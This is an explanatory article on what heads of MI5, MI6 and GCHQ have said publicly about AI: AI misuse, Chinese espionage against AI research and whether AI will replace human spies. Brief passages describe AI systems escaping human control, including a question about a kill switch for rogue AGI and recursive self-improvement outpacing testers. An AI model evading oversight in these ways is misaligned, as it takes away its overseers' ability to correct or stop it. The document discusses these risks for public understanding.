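# What the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have said in public about AI threats

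## Who Britain's intelligence chiefs are and how they speak in public

Britain has three intelligence services: MI5, MI6 and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Since the early 2020s, their heads have spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) in lectures, newspaper articles and MI5's annual threat update. They have mostly discussed how people such as foreign spies, hackers and terrorists use AI. Since October 2025 they have also discussed AI systems that might slip out of human control. Because the services keep most of their work secret, these statements are among the few ways outsiders can learn what they think about AI, though it is hard to know how far a speech reflects what a service believes.

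### The services and their heads

MI5, formally the Security Service, works inside the United Kingdom against terrorism, espionage and other covert threats. Its Director General answers to the Home Secretary. According to the *Director General* page on MI5's website, the Security Service Act 1989 requires him to report every year to the Home Secretary and the Prime Minister, keep the service politically impartial, and disclose information only as its statutory duties allow. The last requirement limits what he may say in public. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), McCallum, the present Director General, said that he and the police brief the Home Secretary every week on the most immediate threats to life.

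MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service or SIS, gathers intelligence abroad, mainly through human agents. Its head is titled Chief and nicknamed "C". The UK government's *Britain's secret frontline* (2010) summarises a speech in which Sir John Sawers, then Chief, explained the chain of command. Ministers tell MI6 what they want to know, the National Security Council gives it direction, and the Chief asks the Foreign Secretary for approval when an operation needs legal authorisation or carries political risk. "In the end, the Foreign Secretary decides what we do," Sawers said.

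GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications and handles much of the country's cyber work. It too comes under the Foreign Secretary, who appoints its Director with the Prime Minister's agreement (GCHQ, 2023). GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and business on cyber security and helps them when attacks happen. The NCSC has its own chief executive, Richard Horne, and its warnings can draw on GCHQ's intelligence. In his first major speech, Horne said the centre could see hostile activity growing "in the intelligence we can access through being part of GCHQ" (Silicon UK, *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*).

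The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of government that tests advanced AI models, and is not an intelligence service. In his October 2026 threat update, McCallum counted MI5, GCHQ and MI6 as the "UK Intelligence Community" and described AISI as a partner that the three work with closely, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). The AI Threat Assessment Centre, which he announced in the same speech, is part of MI5.

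Ken McCallum has led MI5 since April 2020. He has a mathematics degree from Glasgow and, before his promotion, was the deputy in charge of all MI5's operations and investigations, according to the UK government's *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*. Sir Richard Moore was Chief of MI6 until autumn 2025, when Blaise Metreweli succeeded him as the 18th Chief and the first woman in the post. She joined as a case officer in 1999 and became Chief after working in Q section, the part of MI6 responsible for technology and innovation, according to TRT World's *UK names first female head of MI6, rewriting rules of spy game*.

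Sir Jeremy Fleming ran GCHQ from 2017 until 2023. Anne Keast-Butler succeeded him in May 2023 and was still Director at the start of December 2026, when *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quoted her on the appointment. Horne has led the NCSC since October 2024.

These careers overlap a good deal. McCallum, Fleming and Keast-Butler had each been Deputy Director General of MI5 before they took charge of a service, and Metreweli had held director-level posts there. PublicTechnology's *GCHQ appoints first female leader* notes the shared background of Fleming and Keast-Butler, the two GCHQ chiefs. When two chiefs use similar language about AI, it would therefore be a mistake to assume they reached the same view independently.

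### How the chiefs came to speak openly

"Avowal" is the British term for the formal process by which the state acknowledges an intelligence officer's identity. Martin (2026) defines it in roughly this way in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*. An avowed chief is publicly named and can speak on the record, which is fairly new.

Stella Rimington, who led MI5 from 1992 to 1996, was the first Director General whose appointment the government announced. Accounts of the date differ. *Breaking the mould as the first female Director General of MI5* (Rimington, 2016) places the announcement at the end of 1991, while *Since the Cold War*, by the historian Christopher Andrew, links it to her taking up the post in March 1992. According to the biography on MI5's website, *Dame Stella Rimington*, she became the first "publicly acknowledged" head a year after her appointment. The most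 likely explanation for the later date is MI5's first photocall, in July 1993, where she posed for cameras and launched a brochure about the service's work (Macau Daily Times, *1993 Secret Service goes public*, 2025). In June 1994 she gave a televised lecture on whether security and democracy conflict, which Andrew counts as the first public appearance by a head of MI5. Later that year she went before the Intelligence and Security Committee, a new group of parliamentarians who oversee the services.

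MI6 took longer to go public. Sawers told the Society of Editors on 28 October 2010, in what he believed was the first public speech by a serving Chief, that the government had only admitted in 1994 that the service existed. "We British move slowly on such things," he added, in the text that appears in Pro Rhetoric's *What value do we get from secrecy*. He said he was speaking because debate about MI6 was ill-informed, which he blamed partly on the service's own determination to protect its secrets. GCHQ's Director, Iain Lobban, had recently given that agency's first public speech, on cyber warfare, as Channel 4 News' *LIVE BLOG* (2010) noted on the day Sawers spoke.

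The Director General is the only publicly acknowledged member of MI5, and the Chief is by tradition the only serving MI6 officer whom the government names, as Rugman (2010) explained in *MI6 chief's 'historic' speech*. Each of those two services therefore has only one person who can speak for it on the record about AI, and outsiders cannot compare the chief's words with those of a named colleague. They can do so more easily at GCHQ, because senior NCSC staff also work under their own names.

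McCallum explained why he was speaking publicly in his first address as Director General on 14 October 2020, published by MI5 as *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address* (2020). He said too much noise about terrorism and hostile states risks "giving oxygen to those who mean us harm". But he thought it healthy for the head of MI5 to offer, from time to time, "the best balanced view we can" of covert threats. He also wanted MI5 to be more visible so that it could find new partners and recruit talented people.

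He went further in the 2021 update, saying that the public deserves to know what shapes MI5's priorities and that the threats can now touch anyone's life. He added that people who know what the staff are really like may consider working there, and that he was proud of those staff, who cannot receive individual recognition. He also argued for a new law against state threats, saying that working as an undeclared foreign agent in Britain was not a crime, and pressed technology companies to let the authorities read encrypted messages under warrant. A threat update is therefore partly a briefing and partly a case for recruits, cooperation and legal powers. Those aims don't make its factual claims false, but they are likely to influence which topics it covers.

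### Kinds of statement, and the language of probability

Scripted speeches are the most visible way the chiefs speak in public. McCallum usually gives MI5's threat updates at its headquarters, Thames House, and MI5 posts the text online. Keast-Butler gave the first GCHQ annual lecture in May 2026 at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of GCHQ's predecessor.

Press offices often release parts of a speech in advance. The UK government's *MI6 Chief says the "front line is everywhere" in first speech* (2025) previewed Metreweli's first speech as Chief, on 15 December 2025. It describes what she "will say", joins a handful of passages with ellipses, and lists a Foreign Office contact for journalists. Reporters who work from such a notice see only the passages that officials picked, so a full transcript is better evidence than their stories.

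The chiefs' answers to questions are sometimes more informative than their prepared remarks. In his script in October 2026, McCallum named bioweapons as the misuse of AI he gave most weight to. He separated two routes to that harm only in the questions afterwards: AI could pass dangerous knowledge to people who lack it, or it could generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports both the script and the answers. A chief who is thinking aloud chooses words less carefully, though, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single word.

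A press briefing puts the chief in front of journalists, on terms that the service sets. Briefings can be hard to distinguish from speeches. The BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020) called McCallum's address that year a media briefing, while MI5 published the text as a public speech, and both descriptions are fair. Off-the-record talks are more private. Sawers gave one in February 2010 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, whose notice gives his theme, the context and priorities of MI6, but doesn't quote him. A newspaper article under a chief's name, by contrast, is public and permanent, and the author can polish every sentence, but readers can't ask follow-up questions.

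A formal intelligence assessment differs from all of these because analysts write it to common rules. They should separate judgements that rest on information from judgements that rest only on assumptions, and include contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement, according to the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets the standards.) They should also express likelihood through the probability yardstick, a scale that ties certain words to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its seven steps:

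| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The gaps between the ranges likewise save them from arguing about whether something is 77% or 78% likely. Newcomers can misread some of the terms, such as "realistic possibility", which sounds faint in ordinary speech but means a little under an even chance on the yardstick.

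Alongside the probability, analysts give a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which describes how well founded the judgement is. The rating depends on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An event can therefore be "likely" with low confidence if the evidence points one way but is thin, or if the situation could soon change. Forecasts about AI would presumably tend to get lower ratings because the subject is complex and changeable.

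Speeches don't have to follow these rules, even when they draw on an assessment. In June 2026 Horne told an audience at RUSI that many vulnerabilities which organisations tolerate today "will be exploited in conflict tomorrow". His statement drew on an NCSC assessment, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026), that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI cyber capabilities against known weaknesses in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. "Highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. Horne's sentence left out that probability, the 2028 date and the specific target.

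More often a chief says "could" or "may", which doesn't give a probability. The guidance on the yardstick warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is. McCallum used this form in his first answer on bioweapons, when he said that unsophisticated actors may gain capability if the guardrails on AI models do not work as intended. This is a reasonable reply to a question. The audience learns what MI5 worries about, but not whether MI5 thinks the chance is one in three or one in a thousand.

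### The AI terms the chiefs use

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those models change, so warnings from 2023 and 2026 may concern very different systems even when the wording is the same. An *AI agent* pursues a goal through a series of steps, such as running code or using websites, without a person approving each one. Keast-Butler used both ideas at Bletchley Park, where she spoke of "increasingly sophisticated agents, and greater system autonomy", as LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good* reported.

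*Misuse risk* is the danger that people will use AI to do harm. McCallum's examples in October 2026 included propaganda tailored to the individual and terrorists who seek to use AI to improve their reconnaissance. Security services are familiar with this kind of threat because there is still a human adversary to find and stop. *Loss of control* means harm from AI systems that act outside human oversight, whoever built them, and it can happen without anyone having hostile intent. Both can occur in one event, such as when a criminal releases an AI agent and then cannot stop it.

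The *alignment problem* is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. McCallum used the term for "the potential risks posed by AI itself", saying that humans have no experience of facing an actor smarter than they are. This explains why a failure of alignment could be dangerous, but it doesn't define the problem. A system can pursue the wrong goal without being smarter than people, who then have a good chance of noticing and switching it off.

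*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research, and so on. The main worry for oversight is speed. If each round is shorter than the last, testers have less time to understand each generation before it helps build the next.

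## AI research as a target for foreign spies: the October 2023 warning at Stanford

Misuse and loss of control are risks once an AI system is running, but a foreign state can also try to steal the system or the research behind it. On 17 October 2023, at Stanford University in California, McCallum and the heads of four allied security services warned that China was stealing advanced technology from companies and universities.

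### Who spoke, and why they chose Stanford

McCallum shared the stage with his counterparts from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Christopher Wray of America's FBI, Mike Burgess of Australia's ASIO, David Vigneault of Canada's CSIS and Andrew Hampton of New Zealand's NZSIS. Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State who directs the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, chaired the discussion. Wray said that the five met all the time but had never appeared in public together, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript (2023). The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* put the audience at more than 450. The BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage* reported that the chiefs also held a closed session with entrepreneurs and investors.

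Stanford is in Silicon Valley, and Wray said the chiefs wanted to speak to people there because much innovation happens in very small companies. These companies' technology can attract China's interest before the founders have learned how to protect it. McCallum said that MI5 had for years guarded government and military secrets, as well as critical infrastructure. It now also had to reach university researchers, start-ups and university spin-outs, many of whom had never thought national security had anything to do with them.

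AI came first in Wray's list of the technologies that adversaries want, ahead of quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics. He said that China was keen to steal American AI and had already stolen more personal and corporate data than any other nation. With better AI it could make more use of that data and improve its hacking. On this account theft leads to misuse. McCallum put the stakes more broadly in a statement for MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023), where he said that states which lead in fields like AI "will have the power to shape all our futures". (He also told the BBC that AI could make Chinese interference in politics more effective.)

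Stealing AI can mean copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and then running the model without paying to train it. It can also mean taking the code or research data, or persuading someone who knows how the work is done to explain it. Wray didn't say which of these he meant. McCallum's examples mostly concern research and know-how, which a foreign service can obtain through people, investments and partnerships as well as by hacking.

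### How the approaches work

McCallum had described the online approach most fully in July 2022, when he and Wray addressed business and academic leaders at Thames House. His example was a British aviation expert who was contacted online and, after what looked like a recruitment process, received an attractive job offer (MI5, 2022). He travelled to China twice, where his hosts wined and dined him. They then asked him for detailed technical information about military aircraft and paid him for it. Chinese intelligence officers ran the "company" behind the job offer, and MI5 stepped in at that point.

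The early stages can look harmless. According to MI5's account in *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, Chinese intelligence officers use false personas to find people and first hire them as freelance consultants to write "geopolitical reports" for Chinese companies, some of them real. A consultant could presumably write such a report from public sources, so the first paid job need not involve any secrets. To explain the danger, McCallum quoted MI5 advice from 1990 that described the aim as building a friendship that creates "a debt of obligation" and makes later requests hard to refuse. He said the internet had increased the scale of this, but the tactics were identical.

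In a lecture at the University of Glasgow in June 2023, McCallum named AI among the fields that interest hostile states (MI5, 2023). He said this interest can take the form of a conference invitation, a proposal to collaborate, or a postgraduate with links to a state body. He also warned universities about donations with conditions attached and jointly funded research that makes them dependent on the funder. Approaches to academics are hard to spot because they may look like ordinary university life, and most conference invitations are genuine.

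Buying into a company is another way to obtain technology. McCallum told the BBC at Stanford that in the previous year MI5 had seen more than 20 cases in which Chinese companies considered or tried to gain access to sensitive British technology while hiding China's full role, often through complicated company structures. MI5 believed that one Chinese company had acquired stolen research data from a leading British university. In the 2022 address McCallum described a transfer that needed no concealment. Smith's Harlow, an engineering firm, agreed in 2017 to sell know-how to a Chinese company in three stages. The buyer paid £3 million for the first stage, obtained more of the firm's intellectual property, and abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020.

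These cases make the methods believable, but they are weaker evidence about how much AI research China had obtained by 2023. The detailed ones come from aviation and engineering, and in the others McCallum spoke only of "sensitive" technology or research data. Burgess made the largest claim at Stanford, that Chinese theft of intellectual property and expertise was "unprecedented in human history", but he gave no figure for it on stage. China has consistently denied such accusations.

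### What the figure of 20,000 counts

McCallum told the BBC that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK over professional networking sites such as LinkedIn. The BBC described this as double the previously reported figure.

The comparison is loose because the figure of 10,000 has been reported with different units and time periods. In April 2021, the BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reported MI5's figure of at least 10,000 UK nationals approached over five years through fake profiles, which it attributed to "hostile states" in general. That July, according to MI5's text, McCallum spoke of over 10,000 "disguised approaches" from foreign spies, though one person can receive several. In May 2022, the UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online* put the number at over 10,000 people "in the last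 year".

It's hard to say how fast the approaches grew. If both totals are cumulative and all the early cases were Chinese, MI5 found about 10,000 people in the five years to April 2021 and another 10,000 in the next two and a half years, which is twice the yearly rate. If some of the early cases were Russian or Iranian, the Chinese increase was larger. But part of any increase may come from better detection. MI5's Think Before You Link campaign asked people to report suspicious profiles, and by July 2022 reports from users of its app had produced more than 100 new intelligence leads.

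The total also includes people who ignored the message, so it doesn't measure thefts. The early figure covered staff in virtually every government department and doesn't show how many were AI researchers. Luke de Pulford, who directs the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, said in *How Chinese spies seek state secrets* that Beijing can send tens of thousands of messages and benefit if one or two people reply. By that reasoning, 20,000 approaches might yield a handful of agents, who could still do serious harm.

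Attribution is also a problem. LinkedIn stopped 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, and three quarters of the 1,000 British professionals in a University of Portsmouth survey said they had received requests from suspicious profiles. The UK government cited both figures when it launched the app. Fraudsters presumably run many of those profiles, so MI5 has to pick out the spies, and outsiders can't check how well it does so. The number is best read as a sign that the method is common and cheap.

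### The advice to start-ups and universities

The chiefs came to Stanford with five shared principles for technology companies. When Rice asked what they were, McCallum offered to "reel off" the list but thought it a poor use of her time, and referred the audience to the website.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the arm of MI5 that gives protective security advice, published fuller guidance with the NCSC the same day, called Secure Innovation. It is for start-ups and university spin-outs with little security expertise, and includes a free quick-start guide. According to MI5, it covers investments, supply chains, travel, IT networks and cloud computing, with measures in proportion to the risk. McCallum said at Stanford that it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard an intelligence target as MI5 should be. The other Five Eyes countries adopted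 the British guidance the following year, according to the NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared advice tech startups*.

These headings are meant for any technology company, so an AI developer would need to apply them to its own assets, for instance by deciding who can copy a model's weights. In 2022, McCallum had suggested a way to start when he asked whether organisations knew what their "crown jewels" were and had the right controls on their funders and partners.

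MI5 had already developed a separate campaign for universities, Trusted Research, with academics. As evidence that it worked, McCallum said in Glasgow that 84% of UK research organisations had begun to adapt their processes. At Stanford he applied the figure more narrowly, to universities that had received the guidance, but neither claim shows whether theft fell.

In April 2024 McCallum briefed the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, 24 leading research universities, on the threat from foreign states. The government was considering having MI5 vet key researchers in a small proportion of academic work, especially work with both civilian and military uses, according to The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage*. Tim Bradshaw, the Russell Group's chief executive, supported security clearances for key staff and suggested a fund to help universities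 pay for security.

### Suspicion of Chinese researchers, and the cost to open science

Rice raised the objection that some early American efforts had seemed to treat ethnic background as a reason for suspicion, and that Asian Americans had felt targeted. Wray replied that the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and that Chinese Americans were often the victims. He described a student at an American university who praised the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within a day, Chinese security officers had visited the student's family in China.

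McCallum has made the same distinction. In 2022 he said he was "not talking about Chinese people", and that having almost 150,000 Chinese students in British universities was, in almost all cases, good for them and for Britain. He added that if an authoritarian Party accused him of Sinophobia, he trusted the audience would see the irony. That is a fair answer to the Party, but it does little to help a Chinese postgraduate in a British AI laboratory whose colleagues have just heard the warning.

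The chiefs' own descriptions of the threat make the distinction harder to maintain. Vigneault asked the Stanford audience not to stigmatise anyone, but earlier in the same discussion he had said that Chinese law could force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to help its intelligence service. A listener who took that literally would treat ancestry as a risk. McCallum was more careful in Glasgow and referred to postgraduates whom state organisations can pressure, but a supervisor acting on that will probably still start with nationality. Rules about who funds a project, or which military university a partner belongs to, avoid much of this problem because they concern institutions.

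A second objection is that security slows research down. Neil Ashdown, a doctoral researcher at Royal Holloway who studies how intelligence services work with private organisations, told The Record that frontier research depends on collaboration and speed, so overly strict controls could damage the work they are meant to protect. He gave AI as a prime example of a field where it is hard to tell which projects matter for national security. Export controls don't resolve this difficulty because, as the same article noted, they rarely cover emerging technologies such as AI algorithms.

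McCallum replies that security is "a prerequisite for openness", and he wants universities to stay open by default while avoiding the most egregious risks. His example at Stanford was a doctoral student in advanced robotics sponsored by the People's Liberation Army. Few people would defend that arrangement, but the example doesn't resolve Ashdown's harder cases, such as an AI method that looks harmless when a researcher publishes it but may help a foreign intelligence service years later.

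### Technology theft since 2023

McCallum returned to the subject in his October 2025 threat update, describing "clandestine technology transfer" and "a steady stream of attempts to lure UK academic experts" (Hull & Humber Chamber, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, 2025). The NPSA had published advice that week for people unsure whether an online job advert is too good to be true. The following month, MI5 warned Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles that it said were fronts for Chinese espionage. Economists and think tank consultants had received similar approaches, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure fabrication".

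MI5 was much more specific about AI on 30 September 2026, when it published an "Espionage Alert" on the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said that CGTRI had "very strong ties" to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and existed mainly to fund academic research that improves the ministry's ability to spy. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reported that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects CGTRI funded. TheTOPICS included AI, cybersecurity and steganography (hiding messages inside other material), so the academics did not necessarily all work on AI. The embassy called these allegations "baseless" too, and accused MI5 of undermining research cooperation, according to Hindustan Times' *UK spy agency MI5 accuses Chinese institution of espionage*.

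If MI5 is right, this operation differed from the one that targeted the aviation expert. The academics did research that a funder paid for, and the harm came from what the ministry could do with the results. Nobody needed to trick them into handing over a secret, so advice about suspicious LinkedIn messages would not have helped. Checking who ultimately paid for the project might have, though MI5 accepted that many of the academics acted in good faith and did not know of the institute's ties to the ministry.

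The alert also changes the legal position. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit an offence by helping a foreign intelligence service if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that their conduct is likely to help it. Continental Wire pointed out in *MI5 has made ‘I didn’t know’ harder* that an academic who continues with CGTRI will now struggle to plead ignorance. Peter Mathieson, vice-chancellor of the University of Edinburgh, said MI5's position was that past links were not an offence, because nobody had told the academics of the risk. Two weeks later, McCallum said in his 2026 threat update that the Act was in use, including against threats from China, as 24 Chasa reported in *MИ5 отделя повече ресурси срещу заплахите от чужди държави*. Universities have a lot to check, because British and Chinese researchers published about 150,000 papers together between 2013 and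 2022.

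## MI6 on whether AI will replace human spies, 2021 to 2025

MI6 officers find people abroad who have access to information the British government wants, win their trust and persuade them to pass it on, much as the foreign officers who worried MI5 try to do. MI6 calls these people agents and what they provide human intelligence. Three successive Chiefs have argued that AI will not make this work obsolete. Two of them, Alex Younger and Sir Richard Moore, also said that human intelligence would become more important, while admitting that digital surveillance was making it harder to collect.

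### How the argument developed

Younger was already making this argument in December 2018. In *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, he said at the University of St Andrews that governments need human intelligence even in an era of AI, and will need it more as the world grows more complex, because Britain will always have to understand what people in other countries want and intend. But he also called the data age a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional methods of a secret service, which is stronger than most of what his successors have said in public about surveillance.

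Moore gave his first public speech as Chief on 30 November 2021, to the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. He listed AI among the technologies that Britain's adversaries were spending heavily on because mastering them would bring leverage. The journalist Guy Faulconbridge, who previewed the speech, reported that Moore thought technological progress over the next decade could outstrip that of the past century. Moore said that purely analogue spying operations no longer exist. The people MI6 wants to reach have online lives, and its officers must stay invisible in countries full of Chinese-made surveillance equipment. He said MI6 most needed "the talent to turn complex data into human insight", according to long extracts printed by the security news site HSToday. He presented data and human sources as complementary, together giving Britain an edge.

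Moore (2023) made a fuller argument in Prague, in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*. Eight months after ChatGPT's release, he said some people were asking whether AI would put services like his out of business, and he replied that the opposite was likely. He argued that as AI collects openly available information, obtaining the secrets it can't reach will become more valuable. He also expected AI to spread convincing falsehoods, making verified reports more valuable. Agents, he added, do more than collect information. An officer can direct them, they notice questions that MI6 did not know to ask, and they sometimes influence decisions inside a government or a terrorist group.

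Moore then conceded that, as AI overtakes some aspects of human cognition, digital tools may come to predict human behaviour better than humans can. But he said the bond that lets one person confide in another would remain, because some relationships will stay "uniquely, stubbornly human". The headline *Human spies won’t be replaced by artificial intelligence, Britain’s MI6 chief says* (Euronews, 2023) is firmer than the speech. Moore said the limits of what machines can do would move "with startling speed", and he didn't say where they would stop.

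On 7 September 2024 the Financial Times published a joint article by Moore and William Burns, then director of the CIA. Burns and Moore (2024), in *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, wrote that their services used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in a mass of data. They were also training AI to "red team" their own operations, which means attacking a plan as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. Near the end, they described agents as the people who "inform us of our adversaries' intent". This divided the work much as Moore had in Prague, with software processing large amounts of data and people revealing intentions, though they did not claim that AI could never reveal intentions.

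They spoke more freely at the newspaper's festival the same day. The BBC's *World order 'under threat not seen since Cold War'* described the event as their first public speaking appearance together. Moore said that if MI6 did not stay on top of AI, it would "very quickly lose relevance", according to the transcript from the CIA (2024). Burns said AI would not replace the agency's best human analysts, but would let them concentrate on what mattered most to the president. The interviewer, Roula Khalaf, also asked Burns whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks) should have a kill switch in case it went rogue. He answered "Yeah", acknowledged "huge challenges" and then talked about the CIA's partnerships with technology companies. Neither chief said anything more that day about AI escaping control.

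In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, given in Istanbul at the end of his term, Moore (2025) said little about AI but remarked that he came back to human intelligence "again and again". He announced Silent Courier, a portal through which anyone in the world can offer MI6 information on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who is using it. He said many of the service's best agents had been volunteers. *MI6 chief’s farewell tells us how an ancient craft continues to evolve*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, approved of the portal as a fusion of tradition and technology.

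### The steps of the argument, and how well they hold

No Chief has set the argument out formally. Pieced together from the speeches, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is better than people at searching huge amounts of data and finding connections in it.
2. Once everyone has such tools, the information they can reach gives a government less of an advantage, so the secrets they can't reach matter more.
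3. Obtaining those secrets takes somebody who can win trust, judge motives and persuade another person to run a risk, and machines can't do this.
4. Human agents therefore become more valuable.

The claim about searching data is the easiest to accept, and MI6 uses AI tools of its own for this. According to the CIA transcript, Moore said at the festival that large language models can read through the "ocean of extremist bilge" on the internet and pick out vocabulary for officers to use when they approach somebody connected to a terrorist group. If he is right, the intelligence staff most likely to be replaced by AI are probably the analysts who read and summarise at headquarters. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that some enthusiasts expect generative AI to end human analysis altogether, but is sceptical of such claims. Burns's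 assurance covered only the "best" analysts, though it was an off-the-cuff answer.

Secrets may also become more valuable when public information becomes easy to get. Russia's build-up before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 is a good example. Burns said at the festival that almost every other intelligence service thought Putin was bluffing, while the CIA and MI6 correctly warned that an invasion was coming. The hard question was what Putin meant to do with his forces, and better tools for counting tanks would not have revealed that.

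This doesn't show that agents are the best way to obtain secrets. Neither Burns nor Moore has said publicly whether a person or an intercepted message revealed Putin's plans. In Prague, Moore predicted that reporting from "human agents and technical operations" would be especially valuable, and the latter include hacking and bugging. AI should help those too, because software can search millions of stolen files, more than any team of linguists could read. Agents keep an advantage where nobody has written the plan down, or where MI6 needs to ask a follow-up question, such as what someone meant in an intercepted email.

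Human sources can also pass on falsehoods, so the point about fakery is weaker than it looks. Moore himself told his Prague audience about a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who worked for MI6 in Lisbon in 1944 and penetrated German military intelligence. MI6 has a picture of her photographing a supposedly top secret British document as part of a deception that fooled the German high command. The Germans presumably thought they had a well-placed agent. A service that trusts its agents because the internet is full of fakes can make the same mistake, so it has to check human reports against other evidence.

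Moore's argument depends mainly on his claim about trust, because his concession about prediction covers only part of an officer's job. A program might judge a colonel's motives, concluding from his debts, missed promotions and private complaints that he would probably agree to help Britain. It might also draft the first message. But to risk prison or death, the colonel still has to believe that somebody will pay him, hide his identity and get him out if things go wrong. Moore described that promise as lifelong. Generations of MI6 officers helped to look after ECCLESIASTIC in her retirement, and the service scattered her ashes in the English Channel.

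Neither a program nor an officer can make that promise without MI6's authority. The colonel's trust is partly in the officer and partly in MI6, which can also communicate through a machine. Silent Courier already lets a volunteer make contact without meeting anyone from the service. So it seems too strong to say that machines can have no part in winning an agent's confidence, and Moore asserts this more than he argues for it when he appeals to an "extraordinary bond".

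A better argument for meeting in person is that AI can impersonate people. A former CIA deputy director for digital innovation pointed out in The Cipher Brief's *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World* that software can now fabricate a voice, a face or somebody's presence convincingly and at scale. A colonel who gets a video call from "MI6" may therefore be talking to his own country's security service. Meeting an officer he already knows in person would reassure him more.

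Moore said in Prague that people will increasingly define human intelligence as "those things that machines cannot do". By that definition, machines can never replace it, but very little work could be left for human spies. The claim that machines won't replace human intelligence is interesting only if they remain unable to do a substantial part of espionage, and Moore did not estimate how large that part would be.

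Even if agents become more valuable, MI6 may not be able to run more of them. If the value of a good source doubled but the cost and danger of meeting that source tripled, the service would have fewer agents. Whether this happens depends more on how AI helps MI6's adversaries than on how it helps MI6.

### Crossing a border under a false name

Younger often travelled under a false identity as a young officer in the Balkans in the 1990s. Gordon Corera recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6* that the first Chief, Mansfield Cumming, took a fake passport and wore a toupee and false moustache to meet agents. An imaginary officer today might land in a hostile country with a genuine-looking passport in the name of David Marsh, mining consultant. In 1990 a border guard would have compared the photograph with his face, perhaps checked a list of names, and let him through if his story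 held together. He could have returned later under a different identity.

Now a camera measures his face and a scanner takes his fingerprints, and the border database files both under "Marsh". This ties his body to one identity, as Grey Dynamics' *Is Human Intelligence Still Possible in the Digital Age?* explains. If he visited the country ten years earlier as a student, under his real name, a search may match his face to both names. If he has never been there, he can enter as Marsh, but he can't easily return under another name.

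AI matters here because it makes the comparisons, which are too many for a human clerk, but it can make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the database holds 10 million faces and the software wrongly declares a match once in every million comparisons. Each traveller would then produce about ten false matches on average, and the security service would have to tell the real match from the false ones. Age, sex and dates of travel would eliminate most of the ten, and fingerprints would eliminate more.

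Marsh's story also has to hold up to an internet search. A real consultant in his forties has old colleagues, photographs, a phone with years of history and probably some embarrassing posts. According to another article in The Strategist, a thin or missing online profile can expose even a spy with convincing documents. Inventing a few social media accounts isn't enough, because the officer also has to find out where their real face, voice and way of walking already appear, and keep the false identity consistent with them across devices and platforms.

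If Marsh gets through the airport, he still has to meet his agent. Officers learn to check whether they are being watched before a meeting, traditionally by looking for people following them. The Soufan Center (2021) observed that this becomes difficult when cameras and phones record officers' movements, because nobody needs to follow them physically. After Mahmoud al-Mabhouh was killed in Dubai in 2010, footage from luxury hotels exposed the movements and disguises of the team, which Grey Dynamics identifies as Israeli, even though cameras were basic then. With automated search, a security service could trace a great many ordinary visitors in the same way, not just the suspects in one assassination.

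Stored footage also endangers the agent. If the colonel comes under suspicion two years later, investigators can search the archive for foreigners who came near him. The officer has gone home by then, but the colonel still lives there. The prediction tools in Moore's concession could also help a hostile service guess which of its own officials might betray it and watch them first. Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence, and a World Between Peace* (2026) reports that in February 2026, after leaving office, Moore said the "great mystique" of MI6 depends on agents believing that it will protect their identities and work. Surveillance therefore threatens the trust that he thought machines could not replace.

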